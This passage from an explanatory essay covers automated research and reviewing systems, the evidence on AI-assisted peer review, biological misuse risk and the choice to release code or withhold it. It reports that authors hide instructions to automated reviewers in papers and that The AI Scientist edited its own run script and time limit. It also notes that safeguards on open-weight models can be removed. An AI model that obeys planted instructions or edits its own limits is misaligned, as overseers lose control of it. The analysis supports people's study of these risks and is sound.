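|---|---|---|
| Accepts a paper that humans had rejected (false positive rate) | 52% | 17% |
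| Rejects a paper that humans had accepted (false negative rate) | 17% | 52% |
| Balanced accuracy | 66% | 66% |

Lu and colleagues describe the automated reviewer as comparable to humans because the two have the same balanced accuracy, which is the average of the success rates on papers that humans accepted and papers that they rejected. But human committees reject many papers that another committee would accept, while the automated reviewer accepts many papers that humans would reject.

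A venue facing a flood of weak papers should worry more about accepting them. If it received 100 extra papers that a human committee would reject, then at these rates the automated reviewer would accept 52 of them and a second human committee would accept 17. The automated reviewer's figure is uncertain by about 10 percentage points, the human figure comes from a different conference, and neither rate may hold for machine-generated papers. Still, the gap is large, and it supports the idea that automated reviewing makes mass-producing papers worthwhile.

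It may also be fairly easy to fix, because a venue can demand a higher score. Lu and colleagues report how well reviewers separate accepted from rejected papers across all possible pass marks, and the automated reviewer and the human committees both score 0.65. A stricter automated reviewer might therefore agree with human decisions on ordinary papers about as well as a second committee does. This counts against the view that automated review is always worse than human review, though ordinary papers are an easier test than papers built to deceive.

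Most real reviewers who use a language model still make some of the judgement themselves. Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026), in *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, studied more than 125,000 pairs of papers and reviews from ICLR, NeurIPS and ICML, and used word frequencies to estimate which texts a language model had helped to write. At ICLR, AI-assisted reviews gave higher scores than other reviews did, by about 0.25 points for papers written without AI and about 0.63 points for AI-assisted papers. When Sharma and colleagues controlled for quality, they found that AI-assisted reviews were more lenient towards weak papers, whether or not AI had helped to write them. The gap was larger for AI-assisted papers because more of them were weak, not because the reviews favoured AI-assisted writing.

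Sharma and colleagues also had language models write complete reviews. The scores for good and bad papers were too similar to be of much use in telling them apart. Reviewers who used a language model but kept some control were much less lenient. If a conference with a fixed number of places relied on the fully generated scores, its choices would be close to random, and researchers could improve their chances by submitting more papers. These results support a positive β when reviewers leave the whole judgement to a model, and suggest a much smaller one when they don't.

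There is less evidence about how exploratory work fares. Liu and colleagues cite a study of 139 Austrian grant proposals in which human evaluators were more likely to select proposals that people had rated as novel, but GPT-4o was not. They cite another study in which language models paid less attention to novelty than human experts did. Both findings fit the model, although the first study's sample was small. But in an older experiment, human evaluators gave lower scores to highly novel proposals, so exploratory researchers may not do especially well under careful review either.

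### A randomised test at ICML

The strongest evidence against a simple version of the feedback comes from a randomised experiment that Kim and colleagues ran with the organisers of ICML 2026. The conference had two rules for reviewers. One banned language models completely, and the other allowed reviewers to use them to understand a paper and related work and to polish their own text, but not to judge the paper or draft the review.

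Authors could insist on the ban, but 71% of the main programme's papers came from authors who accepted either rule. Kim and colleagues randomly placed a tenth of these papers (1,686) under the ban and compared them with the 15,191 that stayed under the permissive rule.

| | Ban | Permissive rule |
|---|---|---|
| Papers accepted | 27.0% | 26.5% |
| Average score, out of 6 | 3.31 | 3.32 |
| Average reviewer confidence, out of 5 | 3.57 | 3.55 |
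| Average review length, in characters | 3,383 | 3,633 |

The rule had almost no effect on decisions. Some papers under the permissive rule still had reviewers who were under the ban, which could have hidden a difference, so Kim and colleagues also randomised reviewers. In the 940 papers with at least one reviewer randomly assigned to each rule, the average scores from the two groups of reviewers differed by 0.002 points, with a margin of error of about 0.07.

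In the survey, 22.5% of reviewers under the ban said they had used a language model anyway, and 36.5% of those under the permissive rule reported at least one forbidden use. For example, 16% had a language model draft an outline or parts of the review, and 15% had it identify strengths or weaknesses. The true rates could be higher, because award-winning reviewers were overrepresented among the respondents and the survey excluded people the conference had already caught breaking the rules.

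The conference hid instructions in the PDFs of papers under the ban to catch reviewers who used language models anyway. The instructions told the model to include two particular phrases in the review. This method flagged only about 1.5% of reviews under the ban, far below the share of reviewers who confessed anonymously.

Although the rules were often broken and had no measured effect on scores, they did change behaviour. Pangram, the detector that NeurIPS also used, classified 48% of reviews as human-written among reviewers randomly assigned to the ban, compared with 35% among those assigned to the permissive rule. The gap was much larger in the survey, where 22.5% of reviewers used a language model under the ban and 91.5% did under the permissive rule. The survey may exaggerate the effect of the rules, because many reviewers had chosen their own rule. Pangram may understate it, because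 it cannot detect a reviewer who used a language model only to understand the paper. If the true gap was close to Pangram's, a modest effect on scores could have gone unnoticed.

The experiment is good evidence that letting reviewers use a language model for limited help does not by itself make them more lenient. Many reviewers at a conference can use AI without many of the reviews being superficial. In the survey, 84% of reviewers who used a language model said they checked its output very or extremely carefully, though people tend to overrate their own care on such questions.

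The results are much weaker evidence about reviewers who let a language model decide for them, because both rules prohibited this. They also cannot show whether the right papers were accepted, because Kim and colleagues had no independent measure of the papers' quality. Two groups of reviewers can accept the same share of papers even if one group chooses worse papers.

Kim and colleagues did measure review quality, as rated by area chairs. Papers under the permissive rule got slightly better-rated reviews, but half of the difference disappeared after adjusting for review length. They also cite an earlier experiment in which evaluators preferred reviews padded with useless text. Area chairs apparently rely on surface signs too, so rewarding highly rated reviews could encourage longer reviews rather than more careful ones.

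### Are authors already writing for automated reviewers?

Jiang and colleagues cite reports of real preprints that contained hidden instructions to automated reviewers. This is cheating, and conferences can look for it. Subtler methods are harder to police. Liu and colleagues cite a study in which rewriting a paper's rhetoric changed the scores that automated reviewers gave it, although the reported content stayed the same.

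The closest evidence of a broader change in what researchers choose to study comes from grants. Liu and colleagues describe a study of proposals to two American funding agencies, the National Science Foundation (NSF) and the National Institutes of Health (NIH). Proposals that showed more signs of AI use were less distinctive. They were also more likely to win funding at the NIH, but not at the NSF. The study was observational, so the applicants who used AI may have differed in other ways. The findings are compatible with researchers moving toward safe, conventional work because it is rewarded, but they don't show that reviewers' habits caused the move.

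If authors and reviewers came to rely on the same language model, its errors could be hard to correct. Kuhle imagines many papers on one yes-or-no question. Some are independent work and reach the right answer 80% of the time. The rest repeat a single AI's wrong answer. Most papers will still be right as long as fewer than 37.5% come from the AI. If the same AI also reviews every paper and rejects half of those that disagree with it, that limit falls to about 17%. If it rejects more than three-quarters of the dissenting papers, most published papers will be wrong even if people did all the research independently.

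Kuhle assumes that the automated reviewer is equally hard on correct and incorrect papers that contradict its view. A reviewer that could follow a good argument against its view would do less damage.

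## What harm could released code do beyond bad papers?

Bad papers mostly waste other researchers' time. Some people fear that released research systems could also help somebody make a biological or chemical weapon, speed up the building of more powerful AI models, or cause accidental damage when nobody is supervising them. The decision to release should depend on the marginal risk, meaning the harm that the public code adds beyond what people could already do without it. Somebody who could do the same thing with an ordinary coding agent gains little from a published scaffold.

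The strength of the evidence also matters. Sometimes real damage has occurred. More often, a system has only performed a relevant step in a test, and the rest is conjecture. There appears to be no public case of anyone making a weapon with a released research system, so the debate about weapons relies on test results and conjecture.

### A drug-design model with its goal reversed

The best-known early case is from 2022, before today's automated research systems existed. Drug designers use software that proposes new molecules and steers the search away from toxic ones. In a demonstration, Fabio Urbina and three colleagues reversed that goal so that the software looked for toxic molecules instead. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review written with guidance from more than 100 experts, calls the necessary changes trivial.

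Urbina and his colleagues produced only a list of molecules that a computer predicted to be toxic. To make a weapon from it, someone would still have to obtain the materials, make the substance and find out whether the prediction was right. But the case shows why access to code matters, because anyone with a copy of such a program can change its goal, while a company that hosts the program can keep the goal fixed.

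But the program was a specialised chemistry model, and The AI Scientist contains no such model. Somebody would have to connect a research scaffold to a design tool to use it this way. This is getting easier, because general-purpose agents can now operate specialised tools and developers are adding chat interfaces to those tools. Zakaria (2026) argues in *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools* that the risk changes fundamentally when a biological design tool becomes part of an agentic system that automates repeated design and testing, because people would then need less expertise to misuse the tool. That is plausible, but Bengio and colleagues found little research on how much easier the tools are to use when connected to agents, and they consider the effect on overall risk unclear.

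Biological design tools have become more capable. Researchers have used AI models to design complete viral genomes and then built working viruses from them in the laboratory. These viruses infect bacteria, not people. The researchers were also trained scientists with a laboratory, so their work provides little evidence of what an amateur could do with the same models.

### Is hands-on skill still a barrier?

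Experts who doubt that AI has raised the risk much often point to the difficulty of laboratory work. Written instructions leave out much of the tacit knowledge that experienced scientists have from practice, such as how to tell early that a procedure is going wrong. If a lack of this knowledge stops most would-be attackers, better access to information will not help them much. They would also need equipment and regulated materials, which software cannot provide.

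But language models can now supply some of this knowledge. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which OpenAI's 2025 model o3 did better than 94% of experts at troubleshooting virology protocols. Models can also give advice by video and audio while somebody works. The Belfer Center at Harvard considers these lower barriers the most immediate misuse risk from AI in biology.

A troubleshooting test still doesn't measure whether a beginner who gets good advice can carry it out. Uplift studies come closer by comparing people who have an AI model with people who have only the internet. Participants usually work on harmless tasks that resemble the dangerous ones, since a realistic study could break the law or spread harmful information. In a study Anthropic published in 2025, participants got substantial help on such tasks from models without safeguards. Earlier studies had found small effects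 or none, but they used few participants and older models.

Researchers disagree about what follows from this evidence. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, conclude that models can already guide motivated users to develop biological weapons. Epoch AI, in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, concludes more cautiously that existing tests are not strong evidence that language models enable amateurs to do so, but that the tests make the danger plausible and Anthropic was largely justified in adding precautions. These positions are closer than they sound, because a model can give correct guidance even if most people who follow it still fail.

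Nearly all of this evidence is about underlying models, and people can get troubleshooting advice from a model through a chat window, without a scaffold. A scaffold would let the model search the literature, run design software and keep track of many attempts without a person directing each step. That would help most with work on a computer, and probably help a trained team more than a beginner, who would still have to do the laboratory work.

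The underlying model probably matters more than the scaffold. In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all released models with extra safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make weapons. A scaffold that calls one of these models is subject to its filters, although researchers have found ways around such filters. A scaffold that runs on an open-weight model may face no filter, because users can remove the safeguards.

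### Agents connected to remote laboratories

If robots did the laboratory work, someone misusing the code might not need hands-on skill. Adam, the yeast robot that King describes, did its own laboratory work, as did its successor Eve, which screened compounds for early drug discovery. In 2023 the Coscientist system combined language models with automated equipment to design and carry out chemistry tasks. Commercial cloud laboratories now let customers run experiments remotely on a company's machines. King lists connecting scientific reasoning directly to dangerous physical actions among the field's risks.

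Sakana AI raised the same concern in its announcement of The AI Scientist. It warned that a system asked to find new and interesting biological materials, and given access to a cloud laboratory, could create dangerous viruses or poisons before its overseers realised. This was conjecture about a future system; The AI Scientist itself only runs Python scripts.

Ferreira da Silva and colleagues report that cloud laboratories have become a credible way to run experiments remotely, and that current policy does not address the resulting dual-use concerns, which arise because the same tools can serve legitimate research or serious harm. But they found that people had carried out the physical experiments for all the recent laboratory-validated discoveries by AI agents that they reviewed. As of July 2026, they knew of no verified case in which an agent had handled a new discovery from start to finish,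 including experimental confirmation. This is only partly reassuring, because causing harm does not require discovering anything new.

Cost is another obstacle. In *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues expect physical testing to stay expensive even as the cost of generating ideas approaches zero. Someone misusing the code would face the same expense, particularly with a new design. AI-generated protein designs, for example, often don't work as intended, so somebody has to test many of them.

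The owner of a remote laboratory can also check who its customers are and refuse a job. Companies that make synthetic DNA already screen orders for dangerous sequences. These checks are imperfect, but publishing a scaffold does not remove them. Zakaria describes work by Microsoft researchers, who found that AI-generated sequences could get past the screening tools then in use. Their finding prompted the development of better detection methods.

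A release would add more risk if the code came with working connections to laboratory equipment and tested procedures for using it, which a misuser would otherwise need expertise to build. A scaffold that can only run machine learning experiments adds very little to this danger, even if it writes better papers.

### What the figures on biological tools measure

Discussions of open release in biology often use three figures from the Safety Report. They come from two studies, both from 2025.

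| Figure in the Safety Report | Original study | Number of tools |
|---|---|---|
| 23% of the highest-performing tools had high misuse potential | Global Risk Index for AI-enabled Biological Tools | 13 of 57 |
| 61.5% of those were fully open source | The same index | 8 of 13 |
| 3% of 375 tools had any safeguard | Epoch AI's dataset of biological models | About 11 of 375 |

RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, produced the index. According to Zakaria, a co-author, the team found 1,131 tools through a literature search, expert suggestions and a further targeted search. The team narrowed these to 367 that might have frontier capabilities, then to 57 chosen to cover different tasks, types of tool and capabilities relevant to misuse. The 57 are therefore not a random sample, and "highest-performing" is a loose description of them.

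The team then rated each tool on its capabilities relevant to misuse and on its maturity and availability, and combined the two ratings to sort the tools into three groups. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* lists 13 "Red" tools, which are of high concern, and 15 "Amber" tools, which need case-by-case follow-up. The other 29 needed no immediate action. Several of the Red tools can predict mutations that might help a pandemic pathogen evade immunity. These predictions are also useful to people who design vaccines.

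Availability counts towards the score, so an open tool is more likely to be rated Red than an equally capable tool that is hard to get. The 61.5% figure therefore does not show that the most dangerous capabilities tend to be open. It is also based on only 13 tools, so one tool more or less would change it by almost eight percentage points.

Outsiders cannot check the individual ratings either, because the index does not name the tools it assessed. Manlangit, Sorensen and colleagues (2026) note this omission in *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard* and take it to be a deliberate choice to avoid helping misusers. The ratings work best as a first screening. Zakaria herself recommends urgent, deeper testing of the priority tools.

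In *Announcing expanded biology AI coverage*, Villalobos and Atanasov looked for safeguards such as filtered training data, refusals and access controls in a dataset of more than 360 models, and found that fewer than 3% had any. Bengio and colleagues cite the 3% figure but leave out that the most capable models tended to have more safeguards.

A larger count, Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* from April 2026, covers 1,196 models and found documented safeguards for 3.2% of them. More than half of the models with safeguards were leading general-purpose language models, which Epoch included because they are useful in biology. Of these language models, 95% had safeguards, compared with 1.4% of the other models. Epoch used a language model to extract most of the data from papers, then manually checked every entry that reported a safeguard. This check would catch safeguards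 that were wrongly reported but not those that were missed, so the true share may be somewhat higher.

Few biological models have safeguards, but many could do little harm and may not need any. The safeguards that do exist may not work. Epoch AI did not test them, and it notes that if a developer leaves dangerous data out of training but publishes the model, users can train it further to restore the missing ability.

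The Safety Report's figures mostly describe specialised design and prediction models, not automated research systems. They matter here because an agent can operate such models. When a scaffold connects a closed language model to a downloaded design tool, the language model probably has filters but the design tool almost certainly does not. The figures are therefore better evidence about the risk of releasing biological tools than of releasing scaffolds.

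### Could public scaffolds speed up AI development?

Machine learning research doesn't require laboratory materials or skill. A person who wants to improve an AI model with a released system needs the code, an underlying model and enough processors. Sakana AI said in its launch announcement that it aimed to use its process for "self-improving AI research in a closed-loop system using open models".

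The worry is that this loop could run faster than people can test the results for safety. A research system might find a better way to train models, and the improved models would then make the research system more effective. If the scaffold is public, groups that do little safety testing can run the loop too, and no company can stop them. Tomašev and colleagues predict that AI will speed up research most in fields where a computer can check the results, and much of machine learning fits that description.

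People who are less worried reply that the scaffold is the least important ingredient. When Lu and colleagues ran the same basic system with newer models and more computing power, the papers scored better. The organisations most able to build a dangerous model already have the computing power and the engineers to write their own scaffolds, so they gain little from released ones. Small groups gain more from free code, but they cannot afford to train a leading model. Even strong models fell far short of human researchers in Owen and Bye's test.

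This reply is mostly convincing, but it has two weak points. The first is that much recent progress has come from techniques applied after a model's initial training. A small group can try these on an open-weight model at a fraction of the cost of training one from scratch, so limited computing power is less of a barrier than it seems.

Scaffolds do sometimes make a large difference. Bengio and colleagues mention reports that outside testers used scaffolding to get stronger hacking performance from some models than pre-release tests had shown. The same could be true of research. To find out, someone could run one model with and without a released scaffold on the same computing budget, and also compare the scaffold with a general-purpose agent. If the general-purpose agent did just as well, publishing the scaffold would add almost nothing.

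AI systems have improved training methods in some narrow contests. The claim that released scaffolds noticeably speed up the development of the strongest models is still conjecture, and so is the claim that this would lead to harm. But the possible harm is large enough to justify a proper test.

### Accidents in unsupervised runs

Released code can cause accidents even without a malicious user. While testing the first version of The AI Scientist, Sakana AI noticed that it sometimes changed the code that controlled its own runs. In one case, it edited a script so that the script launched itself, which led to an endless series of launches. In another, when its experiments hit the time limit, it tried to edit its code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster.

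Sakana AI listed these episodes under "bloopers" and reported no damage from them. They demonstrate a capability and a tendency, not a harm. The system had to get its experiments to finish, and it may have changed the limit only because that was easier than writing faster code. This explanation doesn't require a wish to escape control. Still, the episodes show that a limit is unreliable if the system can edit the file that contains it.

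Sakana AI recommends running the system in a sandbox, a closed environment that restricts which files, programs and network connections it can use. Software that the system cannot change has to enforce these restrictions. Sakana AI can set this up for its own runs, but once the code is public, each user decides whether to use a sandbox. Someone might run the code without one on a computer that holds private files, or with access to a cloud account that charges by the hour. A loop like the one Sakana AI saw could then become expensive, and the developer would not know about it.

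Agents are riskier in this respect than chatbots, because they act directly and people have fewer chances to step in. Bengio and colleagues add that errors can spread between agents that work together, and that agents built on the same model may all fail in the same way, though evidence of this from systems in real use is limited. They also describe prompt injection, in which an agent follows instructions that an attacker has hidden in a web page or database. Authors could do this to a research system that searches the literature by hiding instructions in their papers, as some already have for automated reviewers.

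Releasing the code probably raises the risk of accidents more than the risk of weapons. Making a weapon takes rare skills and materials as well as the code, but any careless user can cause an accident, and more downloads mean more careless users. The likely accidents, such as a wasted budget or some lost files, are much less harmful than a weapon, unless the user has connected the system to something more dangerous. Public code also lets outsiders check whether the time limit is stored where the system can edit it, and move it if so.

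## Would withholding the code reduce these risks?

The answer depends on the marginal risk of a release, which is the expected harm if the developer publishes the code minus the expected harm if it stays private. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, built a framework around this comparison for open-weight models, and it works equally well for scaffolds. They ask analysts to name the threat, describe the existing risk and defences, show what risk the release adds, consider how people could defend against that added risk, and state their assumptions. They checked seven studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. For example, a study might show that a model gives out dangerous information without showing that the information was hard to find before.

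Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that a closed release is safe, since people can get around the safeguards on a hosted model. A fair comparison with open release has to count those failures.

For flooding, the marginal risk is the number of extra papers multiplied by the work each one creates. If people make N papers with a released system, and would make a share s of them anyway with another tool, the release adds N(1 − s) papers. Nobody seems to have measured how many mass submitters would switch tools if the code were withheld, but suppose that 80% would, and would write just as many papers. Withholding the code would then prevent at most 20% of their papers, provided that those who give up are no more prolific than the rest. The true reduction would probably be smaller, because people who give up that easily were unlikely to submit many papers. On these assumptions, at a conference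 with 10,000 submissions, 500 of them from the released system, withholding the code would remove at most 100 papers, or 1% of the total.

For dangerous research, the marginal risk is the increase in the probability of a disaster multiplied by the size of the disaster. If an attack would kill a million people, a release that raises its yearly probability by one in a million adds one expected death a year. Nobody can measure a change that small, so estimates rest mostly on judgement. The same switching rate can support opposite decisions, because a 20% cut in the chance of a pandemic would justify a lot of inconvenience to honest users, while a 20% cut in one source of bad papers might not.

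### How easily could people switch?

The best evidence comes from general coding agents, which companies sell for ordinary programming. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave three of these agents short guidelines for each stage of research and had them write 117 computer science papers. They compared these with 102 papers from FARS, a closed research system built by Analemma. An automated reviewer that reads only the manuscript scored all the papers from 0 to 10.

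| Source of the papers | Average score |
|---|---|
| Claude Code, with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 | 5.45 |
| Human submissions to ICLR 2025 | 5.42 |
| FARS | 5.06 |
| Codex, with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 | 4.93 |
| Kimi Code, with Moonshot's K2.5 | 4.24 |

The agents' papers cost about $9 each, compared with about $1,040 for FARS. Keeping FARS's code private therefore did little to stop others from producing papers that look about as good.

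The reviewer is a poor judge of research, however. Its scores for accepted and rejected ICLR papers differed by only 0.25 points, compared with 1.52 for human reviewers. The agents' scores fell when reviewers could also see the code and logs, and Zhang and colleagues concluded that none of the 117 papers was good enough for a leading conference. These weaknesses would not deter someone submitting papers in bulk, who only needs them to look acceptable.

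In October 2026, Sakana AI published the code of The Agentic Scientist, the successor to The AI Scientist that uses general coding agents at every step. In *The Agentic Scientist*, Lange, Grillotti and colleagues (2026) tested the system on five research tasks with four agents and a range of models. The choice of model affected the automated review scores more than the choice of agent, which made little difference when the model stayed the same.

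All of these runs still used Sakana AI's own software on top of the agents to divide up the work, share results and check them against a list of requirements, so the comparison doesn't show that people could do without it. In a separate test, Lange and colleagues removed the memory that lets parallel agents learn from each other. Progress slowed, but the best final scores were not significantly different.

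A scaffold can also be very small. *Applying an Agentic Coding Tool for Improving Published Algorithm Implementations* (2026) describes one called AutoResearch, made up of a file to start the work, a file the agent may edit, and a prompt to keep running experiments, improving the code and logging the results. It doesn't write papers, but a competent programmer with a coding agent could probably rebuild it in an afternoon. The best autonomous agent in *ResearchClawBench* (2026), a benchmark covering ten scientific fields, was Claude Code, a general coding tool. It averaged only 21.5, while the best model in the benchmark's own harness scored 20.7.

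Withholding the code might reduce the risks somewhat, because a good design can add something that people would not get from a general tool. *SciNav* (Zhang, 2026) presents a scaffold for scientific programming that did significantly better than OpenHands, a general coding agent, with several underlying models. But the paper explains the design, so a skilled reader could copy it without the code.

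Most of the research systems that Ding and colleagues examined have public code, so one more developer withholding theirs would reduce these risks only slightly. Paper mills were selling bad manuscripts before any of these systems existed, and they have the money and motive to find another tool.

### What secrecy could still prevent

A ready-made tool may attract people who would never have built one. Someone who finds a repository with installation instructions might generate twenty papers out of curiosity or ambition, but might not have thought to ask a coding agent to do the same. This is plausible, but there seem to be no data on how many such users there are. The group is probably shrinking, because coding agents now need little more than a request in plain English.

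A developer who withholds the code can still release it later, but a developer who releases it cannot recall the copies that other people have made. Better models may later make those copies more capable.

Withholding the code matters more when people can run the scaffold on an open-weight model, because no company supervises how they use the model. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, point out that ordinary users don't need the skill to remove a model's safeguards themselves, because a more capable group can remove them once and publish the altered model. The largest open-weight models still need expensive hardware, which keeps some people from running them.

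Open-weight models make it easier to do without a released research system. *Scientist World* (2026) describes experiments that used Claude Code to run models from Zhipu, Moonshot, MiniMax, Xiaomi and DeepSeek, several of which publish their weights. Someone who wants to avoid a provider's refusals can therefore pair an open-weight model with an ordinary coding agent. Withholding a research scaffold would deprive that person only of what the scaffold adds to the agent.

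### When publication helps attackers more than defenders

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, asked when publishing research does more to help people misuse it than to help others prevent misuse. Attackers gain little from a publication if they would have found the knowledge anyway or cannot apply it. Defenders gain a lot if they did not already know about the problem, an effective solution exists, and they can spread it easily.

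Publication most helps attackers who are skilled enough to use the knowledge but not to discover it, a range Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone". A new scientific insight mainly helps highly skilled attackers, while code mainly helps less skilled ones, because experts could rebuild it from the paper. Coding agents have probably narrowed the zone for scaffolds since 2020. They make released code easier to install, but they also make it easier to write a replacement.

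People who favour publication often appeal to the norms of computer security, where researchers usually publish a flaw after giving the software's maker time to fix it. Shevlane and Dafoe explain that this tends to work because programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it to users. Attackers might also have found the flaw on their own, even without publication.

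Other fields lack these advantages. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys. The only complete fix was to replace the master-key system by hand in each building. Some viruses are even harder to defend against, because nobody has managed to make a vaccine for them.

AI misuse often exploits social habits that are hard to change. Shevlane and Dafoe give the example of criminals who used AI to imitate a chief executive's voice on the telephone. People have good reasons to recognise each other by voice and can't simply stop. Peer review has a similar weakness, because reviewers usually assume that the experiments in a paper took place, and reviewing would take much longer without that assumption. A conference can ask for logs and code, but it can't fix the problem with a software update. The security argument for publishing a paper-writing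 system is therefore weaker than for publishing a software flaw.

Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases. They base this on general features of the field rather than a count of cases. They also deliberately leave out the other benefits of publication, such as faster scientific progress, so a release that makes misuse worse could still be worthwhile.

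They reject the popular defence of publication that another group will soon publish the same thing, and say researchers should instead ask, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" Asking that changes the 80% example if the submitters would switch to other released research systems, because a rule that every developer followed would remove those too. It changes little if they would switch to commercial coding agents, which companies will keep selling to programmers. The evidence on switching mostly concerns coding agents, so even a field-wide rule would probably do little about flooding.

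The argument for withholding code is stronger for biological tools, which have fewer ready substitutes. Tse and colleagues warn that a series of releases can add up to a large increase in risk even if each one looks acceptable by itself. The total increase goes unmeasured if every developer uses the previous releases as the baseline.

### Options between open and closed

**Managed access** stops anonymous use and lets the developer limit how many papers each person generates, filter dangerous requests and close accounts. But honest users have to apply and wait, and may have trouble qualifying if they don't work for a recognised institution. They also can't change the system or test its parts the way Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah did in their audit.

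*BioFirewall* (2026) presents working code for managed access to genome design. The software compares the risk of each design with the user's verified status, and refuses some designs regardless of status. It also looks for users who split a dangerous design across several requests. However, the code includes only an interface for an outside service to verify users, and no real authority is connected to it yet. *BioTIER* (2026), a test of how well models refuse dangerous biological requests, notes that such verification can fail because approved people can share their passwords, impostors can pose as them, and confirming someone's identity does not reveal their intentions.

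Managed access is weaker if approved users receive their own copies. In 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model to researchers who applied for them, and copies soon spread to the public.

Delaying release gives defenders time to prepare. A developer could send sample papers to conference organisers, or let security specialists test a system, before publishing the code. Z.AI, a Chinese company that helped write the framework by Tse and colleagues, did something similar with its GLM-5.3 model. It let selected security partners test the model first, then widened access, and published the weights after finishing its safety evaluations. Delay also holds up honest outsiders and gives those with early access a head start.

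A delay fails if somebody else rebuilds the system or if defenders do nothing with the time. In February 2019 OpenAI held back the largest versions of its GPT-2 text generator because it feared mass-produced fake news and reviews. Two master's students at Brown University then replicated the model and published their version, to show that a malicious group could do so too. Their success shows that a developer can't count on choosing how long a delay lasts, though the delay may still have hindered the many would-be misusers with less skill.

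**Code without hazardous tools** leaves the dangerous parts out of the scaffold, such as connections to laboratory equipment or software for designing pathogens. A user with little expertise would then have to find and connect those parts. Legitimate biologists would have to do the same work and may be unable to reproduce the developer's results. The main weakness is that a coding agent can help write the missing connections, and many design tools are public. Tse and colleagues describe a similar limit on filtering dangerous material out of a model's training data, since the model can still use that material if a search tool supplies it later.

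**Use-restricting licences** forbid certain uses and can require users to disclose machine-generated work. They influence universities and companies that want to stay within the law, and give the developer grounds to complain about those that break the terms. But the terms can be vague, so cautious researchers may avoid a tool they could legally use. Kapoor and colleagues note that such restrictions are hard to enforce and easy for malicious users to ignore. A paper mill is unlikely to worry about a licence, and the developer may never learn that it used the code.

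**Safeguards in the underlying model** have an advantage over all the other options because they also apply when somebody uses a different scaffold. A model that refuses to help design a pathogen will often do so whether the request comes from a released research system or a home-made one. These safeguards can also block scientists whose legitimate questions resemble dangerous ones, so *BioTIER* includes a set of harmless requests that models should always answer.

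These safeguards can fail. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, warns that a scaffold may obtain help that the model's own restrictions are meant to prevent. Users can also retrain an open-weight model to get around its safeguards. Tse and colleagues report that training on as few as ten unrelated examples has undone some of the best methods for making a model forget dangerous knowledge. Safeguards do almost nothing to prevent a flood of machine-generated papers, because a request to write a machine learning paper looks the same whether it comes from a student or a paper mill, so the model has no good reason to refuse.

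### Three kinds of system

The case for withholding the code differs greatly among a program that writes machine learning papers, an agent connected to biological tools, and a leading AI company's internal research agent.

| | Machine-learning paper writer | Agent with biological tools | Leading company's in-house agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most serious plausible harm | Many weak or false papers | Help with a biological weapon | Dangerous models arriving faster than people can test them |
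| Available substitutes | Many, and cheap | Many for the scaffold, fewer for tested connections to tools | Few for outsiders, who lack the company's models and computers |
| Likely effect of withholding the code | Small | Possibly large | Small outside the company, and none inside it |
| More promising measures | Limits and checks at venues | Managed access, model safeguards and screening of DNA orders | Secure test environments and outside inspection |

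The case for withholding the paper-writing system's code is weak. The harm is real, but venues can reverse it by changing their rules or retracting papers. Coding agents already do the same job for about $9. Outsiders would also lose the chance to test the system, which is the best-supported benefit of public code.

The case for withholding code is much stronger for the biological agent. The review mentioned above describes tests in which agents completed multi-step tasks involving DNA design, evasion of DNA order screening, and laboratory automation. The developer should withhold the tested connections to biological tools, but could still publish the general parts of the scaffold. Releasing the connections might add little risk, because an attacker would also need materials and laboratory skill. But the possible harm is so large, and a release so hard to undo, that the developer should have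 to show that the added risk is small before releasing them.

The in-house agent is a different problem because its developer was probably never going to publish it. Publishing the code would add little risk anyway, because rivals can write their own scaffolds and few others have the computing power to make much use of this one. Secrecy also doesn't restrain the company itself, and it stops outsiders from seeing how much of the research the agent does. Tomašev and colleagues recommend keeping agents that do AI research in strict sandboxes, without access to the outside web or the ability to get more computing power on their own. A company could follow this advice, and let independent inspectors confirm that it had, without publishing any code.

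### Release, restrict or reform

Some developers want to publish research systems by default. Lange and colleagues released The Agentic Scientist to help others develop such systems collectively. Zhang and colleagues published their scaffold, all 117 papers, and the code and logs behind them, which also gives venues material to practise on. Users can easily switch from one paper-writing system to another, which supports publishing those systems, but this is a poor argument for publishing a system that has no good substitute.

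Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue for restricting access. They accept that this concentrates power and that open systems may help people find countermeasures sooner. But they doubt that openness favours defenders in biology, and they cite the 1975 Asilomar conference on genetic engineering as a precedent for scientists restraining themselves. They propose giving trusted institutions access to sensitive systems through monitored cloud services, with identity checks, detailed logs and immediate removal for misuse. This would suit Google DeepMind, which already offers its research systems that way, though that doesn't make the argument wrong.

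They would enforce the restrictions through computing power because software is easy to copy, unlike large computing facilities. That could work for systems that need such facilities, but it would not work for a program that writes a paper for a few dollars, which uses too little computing power to stand out.

Regulators could also prepare for wide access instead of trying to prevent it. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a paper on British AI regulation, discusses both approaches to biological design tools. One is to give unrestricted access only to researchers with relevant expertise, and the other is to make society better able to cope when many people have the tools. Preparation would still help if a restriction failed.

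Jimenez and colleagues would prioritize reforming scientific institutions. They point out that strained peer review and unreproducible results predate the recent advances in AI. If universities and funders keep rewarding researchers for the number of papers they publish, those researchers will just switch to another tool when one is withheld. Jimenez and colleagues want careers to depend more on depth and reproducibility, and propose that papers come with records of how AI agents contributed. Unlike withholding code, this addresses the motive for mass-producing papers, but changing how universities hire and promote people could take many years.

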